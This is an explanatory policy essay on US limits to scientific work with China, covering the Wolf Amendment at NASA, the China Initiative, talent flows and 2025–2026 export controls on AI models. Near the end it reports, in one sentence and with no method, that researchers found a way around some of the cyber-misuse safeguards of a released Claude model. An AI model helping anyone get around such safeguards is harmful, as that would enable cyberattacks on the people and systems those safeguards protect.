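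His office's report on Jiang came out that October. SpacePolicyOnline summarised the verdict in its headline, *NASA IG Blames Confusion, Lax Implementation at NASA for Bo Jiang Episode*. Some of the alarm had come from internal NASA documents, which suggested that Langley had been wrong to take Jiang on and to let him move around without an escort. According to SpaceRef's summary, the inspector general found that these documents were mistaken in several respects. SpaceNews reported that a separate panel from the National Academy of Public Administration had concluded that NASA had "no systematic approach" to deciding which foreigners could enter its centres. The panel recommended replacing the patchwork of local procedures with central control.

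Jiang's case concerned access and had little to do with the Wolf Amendment, which does not bar American contractors from employing Chinese citizens. But Wolf urged NASA to respond, and its administrator, Charles Bolden, suspended new credentials for people from designated countries while the agency reviewed its background checks.

That suspension led to the best-known dispute over the amendment. In September 2013 NASA turned away six Chinese astronomers who had registered for a November conference at its Ames Research Center in California on the results of the Kepler planet-hunting telescope. SpacePolicyOnline's *Wolf Disputes Effect of Law on Chinese Participation in Kepler Conference* quotes an email in which a Kepler specialist at Ames blamed a law passed in March that supposedly forbade NASA to host any Chinese citizen at such a conference. Two leading American planet hunters, Geoff Marcy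 of Berkeley and Debra Fischer of Yale, said they would boycott the event. The organisers called the consequences of the law "deplorable" in SpaceRef's *Second Kepler Science Conference Statement from the Science Organizing Committee*.

Wolf was furious with NASA. In *Wolf Letter to NASA's Bolden Correcting Record on Restrictions Involving Chinese Nationals* (Wolf, 2013), he demanded that Bolden correct the misinformation from Ames. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Wolf Shirks Responsibility for Effects of China Ban* quotes his argument that the provision "primarily restricts bilateral, not multilateral, meetings". The provision's text supported his reading better than NASA's. The conference was open to astronomers from many countries, and nothing suggests that six postdoctoral researchers were coming as official visitors.

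Physics Today's *NASA will let banned Chinese scientists reapply for conference* (2013) traces the refusals to a temporary NASA policy on citizens of eight countries, although the letters to the astronomers cited Wolf's law. The organisers also wrongly believed that Bolden's suspension was still in force. Bolden blamed "mid-level managers" at Ames (*Text of Bolden Response to Wolf Letter Re Chinese Participation*, Bolden, 2013). NASA could not reverse the decision at once because of the government shutdown, but on 21 October a co-organiser confirmed that the six could register (*Chinese no longer banned from NASA astronomy meet*, Sheridan, 2013). The astronomers called off their boycott (*Astronomers call off boycott of NASA conference*, Physics World).

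Bolden's managers had misread the law, but Wolf had helped create the conditions for the mistake. A manager who wrongly admits a Chinese visitor may have to answer to the congressman who controls the agency's budget, while one who wrongly refuses a postdoc usually faces nothing worse than a complaint. This refusal had more serious consequences than most because it led to the boycott.

### What NASA could still do with China

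NASA has continued to meet Chinese officials in multilateral bodies, and it has used the certification procedure for a few direct exchanges. One concerned Chang'e-4, the Chinese spacecraft that landed on the far side of the Moon in January 2019. NASA had a lunar orbiter that might detect dust from the landing, so it certified an exchange to Congress and discussed the observation with China's space agency. The orbiter could not reach the best position in time, but it photographed the landing site afterwards, and NASA made its data public.

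China's Chang'e-5 mission brought back about 1.7 kilograms of lunar rock and soil in 2020, and China invited foreign scientists to apply for samples. In late 2023 NASA certified that researchers on its grants could apply for the Chang'e-5 samples, but it left the rest of the ban in place. In 2025 China announced loans to several foreign institutions, including Brown University and Stony Brook University.

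In 2017 the Beijing Institute of Technology sent an experiment to the space station to study how conditions in space affect DNA. It bought the place from Nanoracks, a Texas company that sells room for experiments on board, so NASA had no contract with the Chinese university. The institute is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close ties to China's arms industry. The experiment was small and carried little obvious risk, but it shows that whether the Wolf Amendment applies can depend on who signs the contract.

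The United States gave away very little in these cases, because the orbiter's data were public and the rocks belonged to China. That fits the "no risk" standard and explains why nobody has used the procedure to jointly build a spacecraft.

### The bar of September 2025

NASA later imposed a restriction much broader than the amendment. In September 2025, according to press reports, it barred Chinese nationals with valid US visas from its buildings and computer networks. Some had been contributing to its research as contractors or students. *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Akin, describes the change as new employment restrictions on Chinese nationals.

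Under the Wolf Amendment, a Chinese doctoral student at an American university had been able to work on a NASA project because the university was American. After September 2025, even without Congress changing section 526, she could lose access to the meetings and computers she needed for that work.

### Two thousand papers and fewer than fifty certifications

On 14 May 2026 the House Select Committee on China published its study of how NASA enforced the amendment. Its staff searched Dimensions, a commercial database of research publications, for papers that credited NASA and whose authors all worked in the United States or China. They checked each paper's authors by hand, then read the acknowledgements and kept the papers that cited a NASA grant or NASA funding for the research. They excluded papers that only used NASA data and those with extremely long author lists.

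The committee found more than 2,000 publications over ten years, but some of these only drew on NASA's public data. It put the number of potential violations in the hundreds and asked NASA's inspector general to investigate. NASA told the committee that it had issued fewer than 50 certifications since the amendment took effect, for conferences, bilateral meetings and a limited amount of science and aeronautics.

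The two numbers measure different things, which is why the committee found them hard to reconcile. NASA certifies planned activities that it knows about, at least a month ahead. A professor who decides to write a paper with a former student in Wuhan doesn't tell NASA, so NASA has nothing to certify. The gap is good evidence that NASA wasn't watching what its grantees did. The committee also found that NASA had no systematic monitoring after awarding a grant.

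Some of the individual papers are hard to explain away. A 2026 paper on satellite images taken by day and night has authors at NASA Headquarters, the University of Washington and the University of Hong Kong, and credits two NASA grants. It lists the Hong Kong researcher as working on the software, data, analysis and first draft, and the NASA researcher as supervising and obtaining funding. If NASA's money paid for that work, the project was bilateral in any ordinary sense.

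Another paper from 2026 credits a grant that NASA made to the University of Michigan, but its authors all work at Baylor University in Texas or at two universities in China. The committee suggests that the Baylor researcher may have held part of the grant, but it does not know.

A shared byline and an acknowledged grant don't establish when the joint work took place or whether NASA paid for that part of it. The acknowledgement may come from only one author, and researchers often list every grant that supported them during a project, including money that paid for something else. A published paper also can't show what the Chinese authors learned beyond its contents.

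The committee answers that a paper crediting NASA creates "a strong presumption" that the work fell within the grant. If it did not, the acknowledgement was inaccurate, which is a separate problem. This is a fair reason to open an inquiry. A university may also have broken the terms of its grant even if its researchers shared nothing sensitive, because NASA's guidance treats purely US-Chinese papers as prohibited collaboration. Universities can't easily claim they didn't know about the restriction. In 2020 Michigan State's grants office told staff that it would paste the restriction into an email to the lead researcher on each NASA application.

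Prosecutors have had more success with undisclosed ties, which leave written records. In December 2024 the Justice Department announced a settlement with the University of Delaware, which had allegedly failed to tell NASA that a professor on one of its grants worked for a Chinese university, belonged to a Chinese talent programme and had Chinese research funding. The committee later found Chinese records naming him as scientific lead on a small radar satellite. That work appeared to overlap in time with his American grants, and the committee asked whether the grants had helped the satellite but could not answer the question.

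The committee lists other cases that fall into gaps in the rules: researchers with posts in both countries, joint American and Chinese universities on Chinese soil, and projects that involve data from a third country. A test based on a researcher's employer works poorly for someone with two employers. By the time the report appeared, NASA had set up a research security office, acquired software to look for problems and begun updating its grant terms. The committee held NASA up as a model for other agencies.

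### Repeal it or tighten it

Wolf wants prosecutors and NASA's inspector general to pursue violations with criminal, civil and administrative penalties. A Washington Examiner editorial, *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026), also called for strict enforcement. A July 2025 bill, summarised by Congress.wiki (2025), would restate the ban and extend it to the National Space Council, which coordinates space policy for the president. A NASA reauthorisation bill now before Congress would separately restrict federal funds for activities with China. A ban in such a law could last without yearly renewal.

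The select committee argues that China's civilian and military space programmes are too closely connected for NASA to help one without helping the other. It also doubts that China would give much in return, since Beijing restricts foreign access even to its largest database of academic papers. These are reasonable grounds for refusing to share rocket designs, but weaker ones for refusing to discuss a distant planet, particularly when the research will soon be public anyway.

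Critics of the amendment think it gives up contacts that would serve the United States. Ahmed accepted in *Saving Face* that caution about Chinese hacking and intellectual property was justified, but argued that the country should not give up science diplomacy entirely. The space station provides a more hard-headed argument for contact. In 1993 Washington used an invitation to join the station as part of a bargain over Russian missile sales. It cannot offer China a similar bargain unless Congress first passes a law allowing the cooperation.

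Critics also point out that China built a station without NASA. It launched the core of Tiangong in April 2021 and attached the third and last main module in late 2022, eleven years after the amendment. It is hard to tell whether exclusion delayed the station, because China had planned one of its own since 1992 and had never been a partner in the international one. The amendment withdrew little help that China was receiving. Its supporters can answer that they wanted to keep American money and knowledge out of Chinese spacecraft, and Tiangong's success does not show that they failed.

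NASA and Congress have options besides repeal and stricter enforcement. NASA could issue more certifications for work such as sharing orbital data to avoid collisions, which the law already allows if the agency finds no risk. Congress could also replace the "no risk" standard with a test that weighs the benefits, like the one the pending bill on the national laboratories would use for its waivers.

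### The proposal to cover every federal grant

On 29 May 2026, two weeks after the select committee's report, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and 41 other agencies and departments proposed to rewrite the government-wide rules for managing federal grants. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) describes these rules. Among many other changes, the proposal would extend the Wolf Amendment's restrictions to all federal awards and, according to Debevoise's *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026), to countries other than China.

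The ban would apply to "covered foreign" countries and entities. According to the law firm Dorsey, these entities include organisations that such a country owns or controls and those affiliated with its military, intelligence or security services. Grant money could not pay for research, technical assistance or travel involving them, or for a share of overheads. Most leading Chinese universities are state institutions, so a chemist on a National Science Foundation grant could lose the freedom to work with them, which a colleague on a NASA grant already lacks. Research groups have warned that the rule could effectively end federal funding for work with those universities, according to China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper.

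OMB planned for the rule to take effect on 1 October. It received at least 164,000 comments, many of them critical. Much of the opposition concerned provisions unrelated to China. The proposal would also give political appointees more say over who gets grants and make grants easier to cancel.

Congress then blocked the rule through a stopgap spending bill, which President Trump signed on 2 September. OMB may not finalise the rule until 11 December, nor a substantially similar one, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that the bill passed the Senate by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48. These votes are weak evidence of what Congress thinks of the China provision, because members were also voting to keep the government open.

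Despite the block, agencies have acted on their own. In November more than 100 organisations complained to Congress that the National Science Foundation and the Education Department had proposed similar rules, and that NASA, the Energy Department and others had tried to put parts of OMB's proposal into their grant policies. Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) reports their letter, which focuses on control over grants and does not single out the China ban.

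In early December the block on OMB's proposed grants rule was days from expiring. AIBS, a biologists' association, had asked its members to press for an extension (*Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, 2026). OMB had sent Congress its requests for another stopgap, to run until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). If Congress lets the block lapse, OMB can finish the rule once it has dealt with the comments, and opponents will probably sue. A stopgap until March would leave the next full-year renewal of the Wolf Amendment to the incoming Democratic majorities. They may reconsider the policy conditions in the spending laws, though Democrats have renewed the amendment before.

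## What broad restrictions on Chinese scientists prevented and what they cost, 2018 onward

Supporters of the GATE Act and of the proposed grants rule believe that keeping Chinese scientists out prevents more harm than it causes. Researchers have studied the harm caused in some detail since 2018, when the Justice Department launched its China Initiative against economic espionage and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began asking universities about their grantees' foreign ties. Almost all of this work concerns prosecutions, grant investigations or the general political climate. The main studies do not isolate the effect of export licensing, though people often cite them as if they did.

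### Counting leaks that never happened

A government that turns away a Chinese researcher never learns what she would have seen or whether she would have passed it on. It can count only the people it catches, and that number depends on how many tried and how hard investigators looked. If the FBI assigns more agents to Chinese cases, convictions can rise while spying stays the same. The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, published a list of identified spies on American soil from 1990 to 2019. Alex Nowrasteh of Cato told MIT Technology Review that nobody knows how many people have attempted economic espionage.

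The Department of Justice (2021) reported that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. This supports the view that China is the main threat, but the figure covers cases of every kind, so it is little help in estimating how much a ban on scientists would prevent. The Committee of 100 (2021), a Chinese American organisation, sponsored a study of racial disparities in espionage cases, whose author thought they were large enough to suggest bias. That study is also limited by the data, because nobody can tell how much of a disparity in prosecutions is due to bias without knowing who commits the offence.

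### 162 scientists from Los Alamos

The best-known evidence that people take knowledge with them when they leave is Strider's *The Los Alamos Club* (2022). Strider is a private company that gathers data from open sources and sells it to clients. Its chief executive, Greg Levesque, told Federal News Network that the project grew out of a newspaper article about a "club" of former Los Alamos scientists doing military research in China. The article had not named them.

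Strider found that at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos returned to China between 1987 and 2021. Of these, 98 had been postdoctoral researchers, 49 visiting scholars and 15 permanent staff. At least 90 of the 113 staff and postdocs joined Chinese government talent programmes. Chen Shiyi, a turbulence expert who spent the 1990s at Los Alamos, later directed a laboratory that helped develop China's hypersonic glide vehicle. Zhao Yusheng worked at Los Alamos for 18 years and received at least $19.8 million in US government grants, some of it for research on warheads that penetrate deep underground. He sponsored a Chinese postdoc who went home, filed a national defence patent on similar technology, and is now affiliated with the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons.

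That last case is about as close as public evidence comes to showing a transfer. But Strider says it is not suggesting that anyone broke the law, and it counted only the scientists who returned to China. Los Alamos received thousands of visits from sensitive countries in the mid-1990s alone, so 162 returns over 34 years could be a small share of the Chinese scientists who passed through. A list of careers also cannot separate what Chen learned at the laboratory from what he would have worked out anyway. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), which treats insiders as a central part of Chinese espionage, accepts that the movement of talent is a legitimate and even beneficial part of innovation.

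The ban that took effect at the weapons laboratories in 2025 would probably have kept out many of the postdocs and visitors, but it would have had less effect on the permanent staff. At least one of the 15 held a Q clearance, which gives access to nuclear secrets and normally goes only to American citizens.

### Papers with China's defence institutions

Congressional investigators have searched publication records for leaks. On 17 December 2025 the House Select Committee on China and the House intelligence committee released a report on research funded by the Energy Department. FDD's *Recipients of Federal Research Security Funding Partnered With Chinese Military Universities* (2026), a brief from a think tank that wants tighter controls, reports thousands of papers linking American academics with scholars in China's military-industrial complex.

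A Stanford professor held a post at a Chinese centre for high-pressure science while working on an Energy Department award. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar, Chairman Grassley Alert NASA, FBI to CCP-Linked Research Collaboration* (2026), the centre belongs to China's nuclear weapons academy, which has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since 1997. American exporters need a licence to send controlled goods or technology to organisations on that list. The professor had at least 58 papers that acknowledged Energy Department support, and 31 papers with the centre since 2013.

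These findings raise fair questions about how the department chooses whom to fund. They don't establish that anyone shared secrets, and published fundamental research ordinarily needs no export licence even when a listed institution takes part. Estimates of the money involved also vary, evidently depending on which partners and years are included. The House Select Committee on China's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025) counts more than $2.5 billion in Defense Department projects with Chinese partners, while an independent firm cited by FDD estimates nearly $1 billion across the whole federal government between 2019 and 2025 for work with defence-linked entities. Both totals appear to measure the value of American research projects rather than money paid to China.

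In January 2026, the select committee alleged that Chinese defence universities had standing access to supercomputers funded by the National Science Foundation. FDD reports that journalists later captured screenshots of the access portal that confirmed this. If the allegation is true, the universities had a way around the controls on supercomputer parts that Commerce introduced in 2022. Checking the institution behind each account would have prevented this without a general ban on Chinese scientists.

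### The China Initiative in court

The Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2022 the department had openly investigated about 150 academic scientists under the initiative and prosecuted two dozen. Most of these cases concerned whether a scientist had told a funding agency about posts or money in China. Agencies need this information to judge conflicts of interest, but withholding it is not the same as giving China secrets.

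After two years the Justice Department had convicted three academics, none of them of economic espionage, according to ASBMB, a society of biochemists. In a later law-review study, Rowe found that almost all the professors had been convicted of some crime, though prosecutors had charged none with economic espionage. *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*, by the advocacy group APA Justice, shows a worse record for the government, with nine acquittals or dismissals among 24 cases against academics and government scientists. The group's count probably includes people who were not professors. APA Justice also complained that the department had quietly removed failed cases from its public list.

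Two of the failed prosecutions became famous. Anming Hu was acquitted in September 2021 because prosecutors could not show that he had misled NASA (Samson, 2026, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*). Agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his group dispersed, and prosecutors dropped every charge a year after his arrest.

Matthew Olsen, the Justice Department's head of national security, ended the China Initiative in a speech on 23 February 2022 (Olsen 2022, *Countering Nation-State Threats*, reproduced by the University of Southern California). The next day Thorp (2022), the editor of the *Science* journals, argued in the editorial *The China Initiative must end* that the programme had turned up very little evidence of trade secrets reaching China early. Thorp was right about the court record, but that record can't establish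 whether the Initiative deterred leaks, and its defenders have no way to show that it did.

The House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 in September 2025 to tell the department to restore the Initiative's policies, but lawmakers removed the language in January 2026. Scrutiny may have returned anyway. In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now in private practice, described an "era of China Initiative 2.0" to a panel of Asian American scholars (Samson, 2026, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). He said most of the investigations had not yet led to charges.

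### Afraid to apply for a grant

Critics of the Initiative most often quote figures from the survey by Xie and colleagues, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Between December 2021 and March 2022, 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities answered it online. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Most of those avoiding grants feared legal trouble if they made a mistake on a form.

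Xie and colleagues ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, an organisation founded in response to Chen's arrest. They had no national list from which to draw a random sample, so frightened or angry scientists may have been more likely to respond, and they warn that the likely biases exaggerate the Initiative's harm. Scientists who think about leaving may still stay, and 89% of respondents said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Almost as many respondents worried about anti-Asian violence (65%) as about government investigations (67%).

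Even so, the answer about forms is hard to dismiss. The people who gave it would rather give up public money than risk an honest mistake, and stricter disclosure rules would increase that risk.

### Papers before and after 2018

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, examined what scientists did after the NIH began its investigations. They compared how output changed after 2018 for two groups of American life scientists: 35,140 who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 who had worked only with partners in other foreign countries. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general cut in funding.

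The scientists with Chinese partners published 2.1% fewer papers than expected from the comparison group's output, and citations to their work fell by about 10%. By July 2021, the disclosed investigations had involved only 214 scientists, so most of those with Chinese partners had never been investigated. Twelve scientists the team interviewed described lost grants, fewer Chinese students and a reluctance to start new projects with China. The pandemic is the obvious alternative explanation, since China closed its borders for longer than most countries. Jia and colleagues reply that the decline began in 2019 and was steeper in fields that relied more on NIH money. This evidence supports their explanation, but it can't fully separate the effects of the investigations from those of the pandemic in 2020 and 2021.

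According to *Pandora's Box*, Monica Bertagnolli, then the director of the NIH, later acknowledged that government actions had unintentionally created a "difficult climate" for Asian colleagues.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used online CVs to follow 129,223 doctoral students and 50,890 graduates of American universities, and a publications database to follow established scientists. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and those who finished a degree became 4% less likely to stay. Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8 to 11% less productive, and 10% more likely to stop publishing altogether. The study inferred ethnicity from names, which misclassifies some people, and the CVs come only from those who chose to post them.

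The changes began around 2016, two years before the China Initiative, and this timing matters more than these technical problems. The changes also extended to people with no professional ties to China. Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility did more damage than formal policy. If they are right, the figures do not measure the harm done by any particular rule, and repealing one might undo little of the damage. A narrow rule can also have wide effects if people take it as a sign that they are unwelcome.

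The 10% fall in citations may overstate any decline in the quality of the work. Flynn and colleagues also found that scientists in China cited American research less after 2016. If those scientists cited their former American partners less too, the partners' citations would have fallen even if their work was just as good.

Flynn and colleagues found little or no loss of output among researchers in China who had relied on American science, but Jia and colleagues found that the fields hit hardest in the United States also grew more slowly in China. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, which favours a less confrontational foreign policy, Simon (2026) argues that restrictions weaken American talent more than they weaken China. Flynn's results support that claim, while Jia's suggest that both countries lost.

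### Who leaves, and who no longer comes

According to Samson, 900 Chinese-born scientists left the United States in 2010 and more than 2,600 left in 2021. ICAS, a think tank on US-China relations, reports that 48% of those who left in 2010 went to China, compared with 67% in 2021. That implies about 1,750 moves from the United States to China in 2021. But World Journal's *頂尖華人學者加速離美 背後原因是？* (2026) describes a study, published in July 2026, that found only 1,409 scholars returning to China from the entire world in 2022. The study inferred moves from the institutions that 1.2 million scholars named on their papers, so it can miss people who joined companies. The exact numbers are not very reliable, but both counts rise steeply.

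Much of the rise in scientists returning to China came before the Initiative. Xie and colleagues analysed addresses on 2.3 million papers and found that by 2018 junior scientists were returning at four to five times the rate of 2005 to 2010. The increase then sped up in most fields. Chinese laboratories had more money and better jobs to offer by then, and some of these people would have gone home whatever the US government did.

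Departures in 2025 and 2026 are even harder to attribute to the restrictions, because scientists of every background are leaving over cancelled grants and political interference. The Los Angeles Times article *Meet the researchers leaving the U.S. over Trump’s funding cuts* (2026) reports that new physics PhDs left the United States in 2025 at the highest rate in 30 years.

In AI, the people already in the United States have mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 researchers who had taken their first degrees in China, worked at American institutions in 2019, and had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three had gone elsewhere. That is close to the long-run rate for Chinese PhDs, about 90%. The sample is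 small, and it says nothing about students who never came. For them, the better guide is where the conference's authors were working:

| Authors sampled at NeurIPS | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Of Chinese origin | 29% | Nearly half |
| At American institutions | 59% | 42% |
| At Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |

American institutions' share of Chinese talent fell while the pool grew. This fits the fall in doctoral enrolment that Flynn and colleagues found, but it also reflects the growth of China's own universities and companies. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) counts 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States, about half of whom started after 2018. It attributes the shortage of older ones to damage from geopolitical tensions, but rapid hiring of young professors would produce the same pattern.

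A few departures can matter a lot. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who went to China, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models many American start-ups now use. Recruiters have also become bolder since Sheehan and Zhuang collected their data. Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* reports that a Beijing headhunter booked a flight to California when Meta announced layoffs in April 2026, and that some of his clients were willing to match Silicon Valley pay.

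### What a published paper leaves out

Excluding Chinese scientists might be worth the harm if it protected something valuable. Scientists often argue that open research has nothing to protect, because the Chinese government can read the published papers. Steven Kivelson, a Stanford physicist, called security a "nonissue" for most university research in China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026). Stanford forbids classified work and most proprietary work on campus, and its scientists publish their findings.

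The House committee addresses this argument in an appendix to *Research Security for America's Future in Space*, its May 2026 report on NASA-funded research. A paper describes the method that worked, but someone who spent a year in the laboratory also knows which experiments failed, how colleagues tuned the equipment and why they abandoned the obvious approach. The committee considers this unwritten know-how often more valuable than the paper, because it saves a rival time and money. A collaborator also sees results months before publication, and some basic research later contributes to secret weapons programmes. The committee also argues that Chinese institutions would not pursue joint work so eagerly if it added nothing to the published results.

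The committee is clearly right that some know-how is unwritten. The Bureau of Industry and Security defends the deemed-export rule on the same ground, and Kivelson's own account supports the point. He says that Chinese laboratories lead the world in much of the work of making and testing bulk quantum materials, and that he needs to talk to the people who run the experiments. He would not need to if the papers contained everything useful.

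But his example also shows know-how flowing to the United States. The committee wants defenders of collaboration to prove that each partnership gave America something it could not have got from an ally. That is reasonable for a project with a Chinese weapons institute, but it is lopsided as a general standard, because the committee does not ask supporters of a restriction to identify a leak it prevented or count the students it deterred.

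Excluding someone is therefore most useful where Americans are ahead, success depends on practical skill and the visitor would stay for years, as Zhao's postdoc case suggests. Even then, it mostly delays rivals, because competent ones eventually work things out for themselves. Excluding someone from a seminar on a finished result achieves little, and exclusion can do harm where the Chinese laboratory is the better one.

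The committee also denies that research security targets Chinese people. It says it is concerned with conduct and affiliations, and points out that Beijing's own policies single out ethnic Chinese scholars abroad for recruitment. That is a good argument for asking who employs a scientist and what she has promised them. It is a weaker argument for the GATE Act, which would bar Chinese citizens from the laboratories regardless of their conduct.

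The same unwritten know-how makes it risky to drive out scientists who already have it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, in remarks World Journal relays from other outlets, points out that researchers who move take with them their sense of which problems matter and how to run a laboratory. An export licence can control what a newcomer learns, but it can't remove what an experienced scientist already knows. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision centre at UCLA, announced in 2019 that he would return to China and later led Peking University's institute for AI. Chinese social media users shared an article thanking Donald Trump for sending scientists like Zhu home.

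## Export controls reach AI models and the staff of AI companies, 2025 and 2026

An AI company has to protect its model's weights as well as the know-how that scientists take with them when they leave. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The American export control list had no entry for weights until January 2025.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an export control on AI models in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited intelligence assessments that advanced models could help people build weapons of mass destruction, mount cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. It added an entry, numbered 4E091, for the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, called these the first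 export controls on AI models and put the threshold at 10^26 computing operations during training.

That threshold could rise, because BIS saw little point in controlling models that were no better than those anyone could download. If someone published the weights of a very capable model, the control would no longer cover unpublished models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the published one.

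Sending controlled weights to any country required a licence. BIS made an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, if they stored the weights securely outside China and other embargoed countries. It would normally refuse licences to everyone else.

Under the ordinary deemed-export test, a Chinese engineer at an AI company in San Francisco would have needed a licence to handle the weights. BIS waived this requirement for "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the United States or the 18 partners (BIS, 2025). The engineer could therefore have worked with the weights without a licence, but a visitor employed by an institute in Beijing could not. Like the Wolf Amendment, the exemption depended on a person's employer rather than their nationality.

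BIS set stricter rules for data centres seeking its approval to receive large numbers of advanced chips, and for facilities abroad that stored controlled weights under the exception. Both had to vet everyone with unescorted access. They were to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another country under a US arms embargo, or for an organisation on the main American blacklists. People who had worked for ordinary companies based in those countries needed extra checks on their continuing ties.

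This test also did not depend on nationality, so a Chinese citizen who had spent her whole career in California could pass, while a German who had once worked for a Chinese ministry could not. BIS did not explain whether a post at a Chinese state university counted as working for the government, and the answer would have mattered to many AI researchers.

The rule had hardly any practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply it. The rule was not formally rescinded until 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). When the government next tried to control an AI model, in June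 2026, the entry for weights was still in the regulations, but nobody was enforcing it.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was released to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners who defend computer systems.

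Within days the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter requires one company to get a licence for specified items, without a general rule. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that this included its own foreign employees.

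The order did not apply to employees with green cards. Rumours spread that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher at the company, could no longer use its best models, but he holds a green card, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* points out.

The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer, including the Americans whom the letter did not restrict.

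On Sunday 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts published a letter supporting Anthropic. On Monday the company's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department. Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). They asked what evidence he had, what would persuade him to lift the order, and whether other companies should expect one. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

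On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but kept the right to change the list at any time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For four days, foreign engineers at Anthropic could legally use Mythos but not Fable, even though Fable was the version with more safeguards. This was probably because Mythos was going to a short list of known users, while Fable would go to anyone who signed up.

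On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable went back on sale the next day.

| Foreign persons | 12 June | 26 June | 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's employees | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed for Fable 5 only | No licence |
| Employees of approved organisations | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed for Fable 5 only | No licence |
| Everyone else | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed for both models | No licence |

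Lutnick's last letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. None of them mentions vetting employees, though the government has not published the detailed terms. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

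### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The June letter relied on two legal powers, one of them from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). The four House members asked whether Lutnick had followed the interagency and public notice process in the same section of the act.

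The other power, in section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for seeing such a risk. But the firm knew of no precedent for using this power against every foreign person.

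Both powers apply only if there is an export. Anthropic keeps its models on its own servers, so a customer in Toronto who types a question receives an answer but not the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers what the government might say Anthropic was exporting.

The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. A control on them would apply to foreign employees who can access the file, but not to customers, who never see it.

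The government could instead try to control certain of the models' answers. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for attacking a computer system might qualify. Commerce would then have to identify the controlled items. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter identified none and restricted the models as a whole.

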